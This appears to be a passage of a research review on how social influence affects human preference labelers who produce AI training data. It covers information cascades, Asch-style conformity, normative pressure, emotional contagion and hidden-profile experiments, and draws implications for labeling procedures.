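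Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use three groups of three people to explain how copying can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. Working alone, two people in every group are right, so six of the nine individuals and all three majorities are correct. The people then answer in turn, seeing earlier answers. In two groups, the person who would have been wrong copies the others, which adds a correct answer but doesn't change the majority. In the third, the mistaken person goes first and misleads one of the others, so the majority is wrong. Seven of the nine individuals are now right, but only two of the three majorities are.

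Frey and van de Rijt also estimated how strongly people followed the tally, and their estimates can be compared with the log-odds figures for anchoring. Changing the tally from evenly split to unanimous shifted the log-odds of choosing the favored option by about 1.8 in the laboratory and about 1.2 in online groups of 15. At the laboratory rate, a person who would be right 60 percent of the time with an even split would be right 90 percent of the time if all earlier votes were correct and 20 percent if all were wrong. Participants followed the tally a good deal, but many kept voting for what they thought, and the influence varied widely from person to person.

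This resistance lets some groups recover. In online sequences of 100 people, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but a wrong early majority on difficult questions lasted to the end. Frey and van de Rijt's model reproduces this difference. At one fairly strong level of influence, the group always reaches a correct majority on a question that 70 percent of people would answer correctly alone. If only 60 percent would, the majority can end up right or wrong, and when it is wrong, only 19 percent choose the right answer. The cascade model's fixed 25 percent error rate therefore overstates the error in long sequences on easy items. It overstates the error less for the short panels that developers usually pay for, which may end before the group has corrected itself.

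In the groups of 100, the tally's estimated effect was also about 60 percent larger among the second 50 people than among the first 50. A bigger tally would deserve more weight if its votes were independent, but by then many votes partly reflected earlier ones.

### When most people are wrong

Enlarging a panel of independent voters also makes a wrong majority more likely if most people get the question wrong when they answer alone. One of the laboratory questions asked where Napoleon was exiled in 1814, and 57 percent of the independent participants picked Saint Helena instead of the correct answer, Elba.

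Seeing earlier votes sometimes helped on questions like this. In the laboratory, the share of correct majorities rose from 35 to 57.5 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. In the online groups of 100, it rose from 9 to 30 percent, which chance is unlikely to explain. Online groups of 15 did not improve. Part of the benefit is luck, since a few early correct votes can lead a group to the right answer when it would otherwise have been wrong. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that those votes may also prompt later participants to look at the question differently.

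Preference labelers could face the same problem with a fluent answer that contains a subtle error, which five labelers working alone may all miss. Showing them a tally would correct the labels on some of these items but introduce errors on others that the panel would have labeled correctly, and the developer usually can't tell in advance which are which. Giving the labelers a way to check the facts would address the problem more directly.

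### Revising an independent estimate

The experiments above did not record people's independent answers before showing them the tally. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recorded these first answers in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions with numerical answers, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198). Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or no information about the others' answers. The researchers paid for accuracy, so the students had no financial reason to conform.

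With either kind of feedback, the estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. An identity helps to explain what this means:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

Individual error here is the squared distance of one estimate from the truth, collective error is the squared distance of the group's average from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people say 60, 80 and 130. Their average is 90. After seeing one another's estimates, they say 85, 90 and 95. The individual errors are much smaller overall, but the collective error hasn't changed because the average is still 90. Someone who looked at the range of answers would be worse off, because 85 to 95 no longer includes 100.

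Much the same happened to the students. Their estimates changed so that the true value lay nearer the edge of the range, and they became more confident in their answers. The increased confidence is worrying for any team that records labelers' confidence or treats agreement as a sign of quality.

The evidence that feedback failed to improve the group's answer is weaker. The students' guesses were so skewed that the average they were shown was often far too high. For Switzerland's population density, the first guesses averaged 2,644 people per square kilometer, while the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues saw a slight fall in collective error in the groups that received the average. They attribute it to the inflated average pulling up typical guesses, which had been too low. A reply, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), called the result surprising because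 earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the pattern of communication affects the accuracy of group estimates. Participants made numerical estimates, such as the calories in a food. They were randomly assigned to a decentralized network, where nobody is much more visible than anyone else, a centralized network, where one member is much more visible than the rest, or a control group. The study compared each person's baseline answer with the answer after influence. Group estimates improved in the decentralized networks and got worse in the centralized ones, according to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

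If everybody is equally visible and moves the same fraction of the way toward the others, the group's average stays the same. It moves toward the truth only if people with poor estimates move a larger fraction of the way than people with good ones, which is plausible if people who know less are also less sure of themselves. In a centralized network, the whole group drifts toward the central person's estimate, whether or not that person knows more.

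In this experiment, everyone gave their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, and no answer had more influence because it came early. Neither is true when labelers vote in turn. A group can also improve a numerical estimate in small steps, whereas a majority choice between A and B either changes or doesn't.

In 2025 Yang and Grenier examined whether timing could explain the conflicting results for two-option questions. In their model, a person's chance of choosing an answer is a weighted average of the chance that they would choose it alone and a group response that exaggerates the majority. If 60 percent of others chose A, for example, the group response is 69 percent. Suppose labelers weight the two equally and would each choose the correct answer, A, 60 percent of the time alone. If a large group answers and then revises, about 60 percent choose A at first and about 65 percent in the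 next round. If the labelers vote in turn and the first two pick B, the third has only a 30 percent chance of choosing A.

Yang and Grenier then reanalyzed four earlier experiments, using questions that 40 to 60 percent of people had answered correctly on their own. In the three where people voted in turn, the groups that saw earlier votes tended to fall into two clusters, one mostly right and one mostly wrong, while the independent groups formed a single cluster. In the fourth, people answered at the same time and then revised, and the groups formed a single cluster in each condition. The fit with the model is suggestive, but Yang and Grenier used different strengths of influence for different experiments, and the fourth had only two rounds of revision. Their simulations of it did produce two clusters when run for 100 rounds.

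In their model, when most labelers would get an item right alone, answering independently and then influencing each other moderately works better than voting in turn. Very strong influence does harm under either procedure. *Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) draws similar advice from research on numerical estimates, recommending that independent estimates be collected before a discussion in which everyone can take part equally.

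### Matters of taste

Many preference labels have no correct answer. If two poems are equally competent and some readers prefer the sad one, a labeler who prefers the cheerful one hasn't made a mistake. In these cases, researchers can't measure the harm from copying by counting errors, so they need to compare the labels people give after seeing earlier ones with what people choose independently, or with what other groups choose under the same conditions.

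Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split these people into eight "worlds" of about 700, each with its own download counts starting from zero. The worlds had the same songs and comparable visitors, so any difference between them beyond ordinary chance had to come from early choices affecting later ones.

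In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among the independent listeners, with popular songs gaining downloads and unpopular songs losing them. Song popularity also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs, judged by independent downloads, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were larger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of placing them at random in a grid.

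A labeling team normally sees only one such world. Its labelers would agree with one another, which would look like a clear shared preference, but another team from the same population might agree on the opposite. The effect may not be the same size in preference labeling. Visitors listened to fewer than four songs on average, so the counts could affect which songs they tried as well as which they liked, whereas a preference labeler has to read both answers. The sorted list also put popular songs at the top of the page, where people would be more likely to notice them even without a count.

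An experiment with online comments is closer to rating a single text. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site an artificial up-vote or down-vote at the start. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, and that an artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. The 32 percent is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 viewers would have voted a comment up anyway, about 13 would do so after an artificial up-vote.

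A planted down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also attracted up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting it, which offset the effect. It is hard to say whether labelers would make similar corrections. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiment, asked whether the asymmetry came from a generally positive culture on that site. A choice between A and B also has no negative vote to correct, since a vote against A is a vote for B.

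Voting on the site was voluntary, so the planted votes might have changed who voted instead of what people thought. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team tracked the same users over time to separate the two effects. The planted votes drew more people to vote, but the team found little evidence that they drew different kinds of people. Within groups of users, the proportion of up-votes changed, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Only the change of opinion would matter in preference labeling, where everyone assigned to an item has to answer.

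Up-votes led to more up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, information technology or general news. Lorenz and colleagues had expected herding to be stronger for opinions than for facts. These results fit that expectation only loosely, since people have opinions about economics too.

Whether a labeler should learn from others' votes on a matter of taste depends on the question. If the task is to pick the poem the labeler personally prefers, a colleague's vote is evidence of the colleague's taste. It might alert the labeler to a quality they had overlooked, but otherwise gives them no reason to change their answer. If the task is to pick the poem most users would prefer, every vote is evidence, and the cascade model applies again, with the poem most users prefer as the correct answer.

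Suppose 60 percent of users prefer the sad poem, and labelers drawn from the same population treat their own taste as a clue to everyone else's. Each labeler's own taste then matches the majority's 60 percent of the time. If the labelers vote in turn and see the earlier votes, the voting model implies that about 63 percent of such items end in a long run of votes for the majority's favorite and 37 percent in a long run for the other option. Almost none would show the real 60 to 40 split, which a developer needs to know if they want a language model to respect both tastes. A hundred independent votes would usually come within about five points of that split.

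## Conflict avoidance and emotional contagion among labelers

A labeler who trusts a colleague's judgment has a reason to follow it. But labelers may also go along with a vote they think is wrong, because disagreeing is awkward or could lose them work. Psychologists call this normative influence. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) defines it as an influence to conform to another's "positive expectations", meaning expectations that lead to good feeling when met and alienation when not. Labelers who talk to one another may also pick up one another's moods, which could change what they like in an answer.

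The evidence for both mechanisms comes mostly from students in laboratories and users of social media. It is much stronger for conflict avoidance than for emotional contagion.

### Asch's line experiments

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity. Groups of seven to nine male students looked at a line on one card and said which of three lines on another card had the same length. People who did this alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. In each group, all but one of the students worked for the experimenter. The students answered aloud in turn, and in 12 of the 18 rounds those working for the experimenter all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant answered after hearing most of the others.

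The 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 percent of these rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. The Psychologist, a magazine, points out that only 5 percent always followed the majority and that most answers, 63.2 percent, went against it. A labeling team has to plan for both people who follow the majority and people who don't.

Participants' error rate rose with the size of the majority only up to about three opponents. It was 3.6 percent against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, then stayed between 31 and 37 percent with larger majorities of up to fifteen. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) reviews an explanation for why a single opponent had so little effect. People of equal standing routinely disagree in pairs without stigma, so the pressure begins when someone is alone against several others. If people followed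 others only for information, the first opinion should have the largest effect, because later ones mostly repeat it.

When one other person gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Their errors also fell, to 9 percent, when the dissenter always chose a line that was further off than the majority's. Participants are unlikely to have learned the right answer from someone who was more wrong than the majority, so it's more likely that the dissenter showed them that disagreement was possible. A labeler who sees a tally of five to nothing may therefore feel much more pressure to agree than one who sees five to one.

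But when the ally joined the majority after six rounds, participants gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left for an appointment instead.

The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 people and five confederates per group, and found an error rate of 33 percent. They report that Bond and Smith's earlier analysis, *Culture and conformity*, found an average of 25 percent across 44 close replications. That analysis covered 133 studies from 17 countries, and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and that rates varied with how individualist or collectivist a country was. A single rate may therefore not apply to all of a company's labelers if they work in several countries.

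Preference labels are often closer to opinions than to measurements, and people conform on opinions too. Franzen and Mader also asked about Swiss politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38 percent. They review an older experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which 19 percent of people judging alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58 percent of those who thought the rest of their group agreed. The two groups were small, at 40 and 50 people. Answers were anonymous, so some participants may have taken the others' views as a guide rather than given in to them.

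### Public compliance and private change of mind

A labeler who gives in to the group may have changed their mind or may only be saying what the group wants to hear. A labeler who has only complied will go back to their own view when nobody is watching, while one who has changed their mind will apply the new view to later items.

We can't tell from the answers alone why participants yielded. When Asch interviewed them afterwards, some said they had decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some hadn't wanted to spoil his results. Others suspected that the majority were blindly following the first speaker, but went along anyway. All those who had yielded underestimated how often they had done it. Labelers asked in a questionnaire whether they copy their colleagues would therefore probably underreport it. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* argues that, given the reasons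 participants gave for yielding, we can learn only a limited amount from Asch's experiments about how other people affect what we really think.

A better method is to change who can see the answer. In a later experiment, reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) had 14 participants arrive "late" and write down their answers while the others still spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5 percent. When the majority chose the most obviously wrong line, no participant followed it, although some picked a line in between. The written answers weren't fully private, because all but one participant assumed the experimenter would compare them with the majority's. Most of the original effect therefore seems to have been public compliance, although 14 people are too few to say exactly how much.

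Deutsch and Gerard separated the two kinds of influence more systematically, with 101 students. In their face-to-face condition, each participant sat with three confederates, as in Asch's experiment. In the anonymous condition, participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Lights on a panel appeared to show the other three people's answers, but the experimenters controlled the lights. Everyone judged two sets of 18 lines, and the majority was wrong 24 times in all. Some participants wrote down their own answers before they saw the others'.

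| Condition | Average errors toward the majority, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Face to face, own answer first on unsigned paper | 1.67 |
| Face to face, own answer first on signed paper | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on unsigned paper | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on signed paper | 1.38 |
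| Anonymous, with a prize for the best groups | 12.47 |

Anonymity alone removed only about one error in six. Many participants hadn't understood that nobody could identify their answers, so the true effect may be larger. But people who believed they were anonymous would still have reason to follow the lights if they took them as evidence.

The prize had a much larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard told these participants that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that everyone in the five groups with the fewest errors would win theater tickets. Errors more than doubled, even though copying a wrong answer hurt the group. Making strangers feel like a team was enough to make them less willing to report what they saw. Seven of the fifteen participants mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others, and nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did.

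Writing an answer first greatly reduced errors, by a third even on the erasable pad, which nobody else would see. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that the pad stopped people from misremembering their first impression and made it feel less tentative. This result supports saving a labeler's first answer before showing any others, but the majority in these rounds was always wrong, so every refusal to move counted as a success. In real labeling a colleague is sometimes right, and a labeler who feels committed to a first answer may also resist a good correction. Participants who signed their papers did no better than those who didn't, so making labelers defend their first answers publicly seems to offer little benefit.

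A labeling team could check for compliance by privately asking labelers about the same pair again some time after a group session. A labeler who returns to the original choice was probably complying. One who keeps the new choice may have been persuaded or may just want to be consistent, so the team should also ask about similar new pairs that no one has answered publicly.

### Named votes, agreement scores and senior colleagues

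These experiments suggest that labelers should feel the most pressure when others can see how they voted. Bond argues that normative influence is stronger when people answer publicly and face to face, and that informational influence is stronger when they answer privately and learn of others' views indirectly. A labeler who sees only an anonymous tally, and whose own vote can't be traced, is close to the private case. If the screen shows names next to the votes, the labeler knows who will notice a disagreement, and that person may be a friend or a supervisor.

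As the previous section explained, an expert's early vote can lead others to copy it because they expect it to be accurate. When a senior person answers first, rank gives others a further reason to copy the answer, even when everyone can see that it is wrong. Felfernig and colleagues advise leaders to keep their opinion to themselves until the group has discussed the alternatives in detail.

Labelers can also feel pressure to agree without seeing anyone's vote. For example, a labeler who gets a bonus for matching the majority may prefer the blunter of two replies but expect 80 percent of colleagues to pick the polite one. That labeler earns the bonus far more often by voting for the polite reply. If everyone reasons this way, the preference for blunt replies disappears from the data, even though each labeler worked alone. The threat of dismissal for low agreement has the same effect, with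 higher stakes.

Companies score labelers on agreement. When OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT, it measured how often candidates' rankings matched those of its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent. Candidates couldn't see the researchers' rankings, so the test mainly selected people who already agreed with the researchers, rather than pressuring anyone to change. Ongoing scores, such as Label Studio's record of how often reviewers accept a labeler's work, can both select people who agree and pressure others to change.

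The Guardian reported a more direct case in September 2025. Workers who rated the output of Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic held meetings to reach agreement when their ratings differed. One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. This is one person's account of some meetings, and there are no figures for how many ratings changed, but the meetings had nearly all the conditions that produced conformity in the laboratory: a known colleague, a public answer and a demand for agreement.

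Paying for correct answers instead is a partial remedy. Franzen and Mader found that payment lowered the error rate on line judgments from 33 to 25 percent. They also review earlier work in which the effect depended on difficulty. In one eyewitness experiment, a reward cut conformity to 15 percent when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In another experiment, 391 online workers answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer, and they chose that answer more often when paid for accuracy. Payment seems to help when people can see the right answer and only need a reason to give it, but to make them rely more on the crowd when they can't. Preference labelers encounter both kinds of item, and matters of taste have no correct answer to pay for.

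### Groupthink

Conflict avoidance can also affect what a group discusses. Felfernig and colleagues write that groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group want to avoid conflict and stay unanimous, and are less interested in analyzing the alternatives. Members of such a group neglect risks, don't exchange new information, and favor and recall facts that support what they already prefer.

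The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink in 1972 from accounts of American foreign policy failures, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Researchers have disputed the evidence ever since. Janis started from decisions known to have gone badly, which made it easy to find signs of poor discussion but hard to tell whether successful groups had them too. In 1993 Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued that experiments had not supported the full theory and, in particular, that close-knit groups did not reliably make worse decisions. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs in 1998 with newer records and concluded that President Kennedy's political calculations explained more of the decision than a wish for harmony did. In a more favorable review the same year, James Esser judged the theory still useful as a source of research questions.

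Treating groupthink as several separate effects is safer than treating it as a single syndrome. Some of these effects, such as the pressure on a lone dissenter, have good experimental support of their own. The full description hardly fits labelers who work alone from a queue, but it could fit a small team that meets every week to write guidelines or settle difficult pairs. Felfernig and colleagues' main suggestions, that leaders speak late and that outside experts join the discussion, take little enough effort to be worth trying there even if Janis was only partly right.

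### How moods spread

Emotional contagion is the spread of a mood from one person to others. Masthoff and Gatt's *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment* reports that most evidence suggests this happens automatically, without people being aware of it. Some people are more susceptible than others, and the effect also depends on how much attention a person pays to others. Non-verbal cues seem especially important.

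In *The Ripple Effect* (2002), Sigal Barsade tested whether moods spread within groups. Business students met in small groups to divide a pool of bonus money, with each student arguing for a different employee. One member of each group was a trained actor who played the same role in one of four moods: cheerful, calm, irritable or gloomy. The other members' moods moved toward the actor's, according to both their own reports and observers' ratings. Unpleasant moods spread as well as pleasant ones. Groups that caught a good mood cooperated more, had less conflict and thought they had done better. A team of labelers in a good mood may therefore think it has worked well without having judged the answers well.

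Barsade's students could see and hear one another, but the best-known test with text alone took place on Facebook. In January 2012, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week (the results were published in 2014). For some users, the software left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, a share of those that contained negative words. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words, about one fewer per thousand words written, and users who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, so small that only a very large experiment could have detected them.

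Even that may overstate the change in mood, because the researchers measured it by counting words. People who read gloomier posts may write in a gloomier style, or reply to their friends' bad news, without feeling any worse. But a feed contains posts about many unrelated things, and an angry comment from a colleague about the item a labeler is judging could have a stronger effect.

The study became notorious for its ethics. The researchers relied on users' agreement to Facebook's general data policy and did not ask them to take part or let them opt out. Critics objected that the company had deliberately tried to make some people feel worse without their knowledge. The journal later published a statement of concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent. A similar experiment on labelers would need their consent, especially as they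 can't easily refuse an employer.

Emotional contagion therefore needs a channel that conveys emotion. Video calls convey it through faces and voices, and chats and comments through tone and word choice. A vote count alone conveys almost none, because "four of five chose A" looks the same whether the voters were delighted or furious. The count can still anchor labelers, inform them or make them reluctant to disagree.

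### A model of contagion and conformity

Masthoff and Gatt wanted to predict how satisfied each member of a group would be with a series of television programs or songs. In their 2006 model, a person's satisfaction in company is the satisfaction they would have felt alone plus a contribution from each other member. They considered two formulas for the contribution:

contagion = ζ × other's satisfaction

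contagion = ζ × (other's satisfaction - own satisfaction)

Positive numbers mean satisfied and negative numbers dissatisfied. Under the first formula, two people who are equally happy make each other happier still. Under the second, they have no effect on each other, because contagion only closes a gap. The strength ζ is the product of two numbers:

ζ = σ × ρ

σ is the person's susceptibility, from 0 to 1, and ρ depends on the relationship and runs from -1 to 1. Masthoff and Gatt expected ρ to be clearly positive between people who share everything, such as close friends, and toward someone of higher rank. They expected it to be small between equals who expect the same treatment, and near zero between people who trade with each other, or negative if those people are jealous, so that one person's pleasure annoys the other.

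Masthoff and Gatt give these ranges and signs but no measured values, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Two labelers, Ana and Ben, discuss an answer on a video call. If each judged it alone, Ana would be mildly satisfied (+1) and Ben quite dissatisfied (-3). Ana's susceptibility is 0.5.

| Ben is Ana's | ρ | ζ | Ana's satisfaction, first formula | Ana's satisfaction, second formula |
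|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| Supervisor | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.1 | -0.2 |
| Equal | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Jealous rival | -0.2 | -0.10 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

With Ben as supervisor, whether Ana ends up slightly satisfied or slightly dissatisfied depends on the formula, and the research doesn't show which formula is right.

The model treats conflict avoidance separately, as a change in what people show rather than in what they feel. Each faction of people who share an opinion pulls a member's displayed satisfaction toward its own:

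shift = θ × n^κ × (faction's satisfaction - own satisfaction) / m

Here n is the size of the faction, and θ is the pressure from a single person. The exponent κ is below 1, so each additional person adds less pressure than the one before. The pressure is divided among the m people outside the faction, including the person under pressure. If Ana privately feels +1 and three colleagues are all at -3, with θ = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, the shift is 0.2 × 1.73 × (-4), or about -1.4, so Ana displays -0.4. With one ally, m is 2 and the shift is halved, so Ana displays +0.3 and admits to liking the answer. An ally helped Asch's participants even more, reducing their errors to a quarter.

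The formula for informational influence has the same form, but this influence changes the person's real satisfaction. In the model, people can only catch the feelings that others show, so if Ana pretends to dislike the answer, a newcomer may come to dislike it sincerely.

Masthoff and Gatt tested their ideas about contagion only with imagined situations, and did not test their ideas about conformity. They asked 24 students, 23 of whom completed the questionnaire, to picture watching a program they liked a little with someone who loved it or hated it, and to say how their own enjoyment would change. More students expected their enjoyment to rise with a happy friend or respected person than with an equal or someone they did deals with. A friend's dislike also lowered expected enjoyment more often than an equal's or a trading partner's. Hardly anyone reported the reverse effect that jealousy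 would produce. Students who scored high on questions about how easily they catch other people's emotions were more likely to expect a friend's dislike to lower their enjoyment, but there were too few students for a firm conclusion. Masthoff and Gatt note that people are good at predicting the direction of their feelings but poor at predicting the size, so the study supports an order of relationships but no particular values of ρ. Tkalčič, Delić and Felfernig (2018), in *Personality, Emotions, and Group Dynamics*, still treat combining personality with contagion as an open problem for recommender systems.

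### From mood to preference label

A labeler's mood changes a preference label only if it affects one answer more than the other. Masthoff and Gatt cite an experiment in which shoppers who had just received a small gift reported, in a seemingly unrelated survey, that their cars and television sets worked better. A cheerful labeler might likewise rate every answer higher, but a comparison depends only on the difference between two answers. If Ana would score answer A at 4.0 and B at 3.6, and a gloomy call lowers both scores by half a point, she still picks A. But an unhappy labeler might find a warm reply more appealing than usual and a brisk one more irritating, which could change the label.

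Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that labelers under long strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. The strain could come from the preference task itself or carry over from content moderation work for the same vendor.

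They show with arithmetic why a large dataset wouldn't remove such a bias. If a fifth of the labels come from strained labelers, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points, its overall share of choices rises by 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, however many labels the company buys under the same conditions. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the validating reply an extra 0.12 in reward. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

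The paper proposes tests but reports no results. Its most direct prediction is that labelers will favor validating replies more as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records of individual labelers, which companies keep private. The other four predictions concern the behavior of trained models. For example, affected models should validate most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and should less often give a formulaic refusal when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. The proposed pilot would measure such behavior in three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It can check whether the measurements are reliable but can't show that labelers caused a difference. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for that model's newly generated comparisons, so any pattern might have come from GPT-4o.

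Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. They say their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines.

Their proposal doesn't require contagion. Two labelers who never speak can both be miserable because they read the same material under the same deadline. A similar mood across a team therefore doesn't show that anyone caught it from a colleague. No published experiment appears to have measured emotional contagion among preference labelers. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign labelers to colleagues in different moods, give all the labelers the same pairs, and compare the choices they make in private. They would also have to hide the colleagues'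 votes so that only mood could pass between them.

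## Early disclosure and the loss of attention to evidence

Anchoring, copying and conflict avoidance all change the answer a labeler gives. Seeing others' choices early may also change how carefully people read the evidence that follows. Psychologists have studied this in groups that need to combine what their members know, mostly with students choosing between invented job candidates. This section also draws on studies of student software teams and scientific peer review. None of this evidence involves preference labels for AI systems.

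### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, each group member's facts point to the wrong option, and only the group's combined facts point to the right one. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example. Three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person has two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so each would vote "guilty". If they shared everything they knew, they would have two incriminating facts and three exonerating ones, and might well acquit.

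All three voters choose the wrong verdict, so neither voting independently nor giving more weight to confident voters helps here. They can reach the right verdict only if somebody mentions the missing facts.

Groups often fail to do this, partly because more people can bring up a fact that everyone knows. Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2014), in *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, attribute this explanation to the psychologist Garold Stasser. Suppose each person has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all three people then has a 78 percent chance (1 - 0.6³) of coming up, compared with 40 percent for a fact known to only one. The chance that all three exonerating facts come up is only 6 percent. If people mentioned 90 percent of what they knew, it would be 73 percent.

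*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information.

An early preference can also keep people from finding the best option, even when they see all the facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested this without a live discussion in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Participants read their own information, stated a preference, and then read the record of an invented discussion that contained all the facts. They still hardly ever found the best option. They judged facts that supported their first preference more favorably than facts that contradicted it, and so tended to keep that preference. This is a problem for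 labeling teams, because asking for an independent label first also gives the labeler a preference to defend.

### Less attention after hearing others' preferences

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested whether people do even worse when they hear one another's preferences at the start. They invented the other members' preferences in the first three of their four experiments.

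*Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the basic procedure. Participants worked alone, each reading partial information about several job candidates. Some then learned which candidates the other group members preferred. Next, everyone received the other members' information, which was enough to identify the best candidate. In one version, according to strategy+business' *Listen First, Comment Later*, participants played members of an airline committee choosing a pilot from four applicants.

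People who had learned the others' preferences were less likely to pick the best candidate. They also did worse on a memory test, which suggests they had paid less attention to the new information. In a mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect passes through an intermediate step, lower attention helped explain the poorer decisions.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt also considered two other explanations, that people who hear what others prefer might spend their effort building a case for their own choice, or might have too much to take in. The first two experiments ruled out both. The third showed that the harm remained even when one of the other members preferred the correct candidate. That is somewhat surprising, since groups whose members disagree at the start usually do better at hidden profiles. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues,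 2006) found this with 135 groups of three.

In the last experiment, 60 groups of three students held real conversations to choose among three job candidates. As in the earlier experiments, groups that began by sharing their preferences made worse decisions and paid less attention to what members said. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90 percent of group discussions start this way.

The attention explanation has good support, but the researchers measured attention and did not control it, so something else could explain the results. For example, hearing the others' preferences might make people feel that the matter is nearly settled, which could weaken both their memory and their reasoning. A labeling team would have the same problem in either case, because its labelers would be reading less carefully. A more important limit is that hidden profiles are designed to mislead. On an item where everyone's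 first impression is correct, skimming the rest of the evidence would save time and do no harm.

### Agreement makes contrary evidence easier to dismiss

A related experiment measured how much it matters whether the others agree. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) had 120 students choose between two applicants for a travel agency job. Each student read one information sheet, picked an applicant, and then read three more sheets, supposedly those of the other students in the room. Together, the four sheets always favored the applicant the student had not picked.

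Before handing over the extra sheets, the experimenter told some students what the others supposedly preferred. There were about 40 students in each condition.

| What students learned about the other three | Chose the better applicant |
|---|---|
| Two agreed with them and one disagreed | 22% |
| All three disagreed with them | 56% |
| Nothing | 53% |

Learning that most of the group agreed with them cut the students' success rate by more than half, while learning that everyone disagreed made no clear difference. But in the disagreement condition the invented preferences happened to favor the better applicant, and Rothmund and colleagues point out that some students may have adopted them. The 56 percent success rate in that condition therefore doesn't show that outnumbered students had studied the evidence any better.

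Students in this experiment also rated how credible and relevant each fact was, and how strongly it counted for or against the applicant. Those who thought they were in the majority favored new facts that supported their first choice more than did those who thought they were alone. This bias explained part of the difference between the two groups' decisions. Seeing that others agree can therefore harm people's decisions even when they read all the evidence. A labeler who has chosen answer A and sees that two colleagues did too may notice a wrong date in A but decide that it hardly matters.

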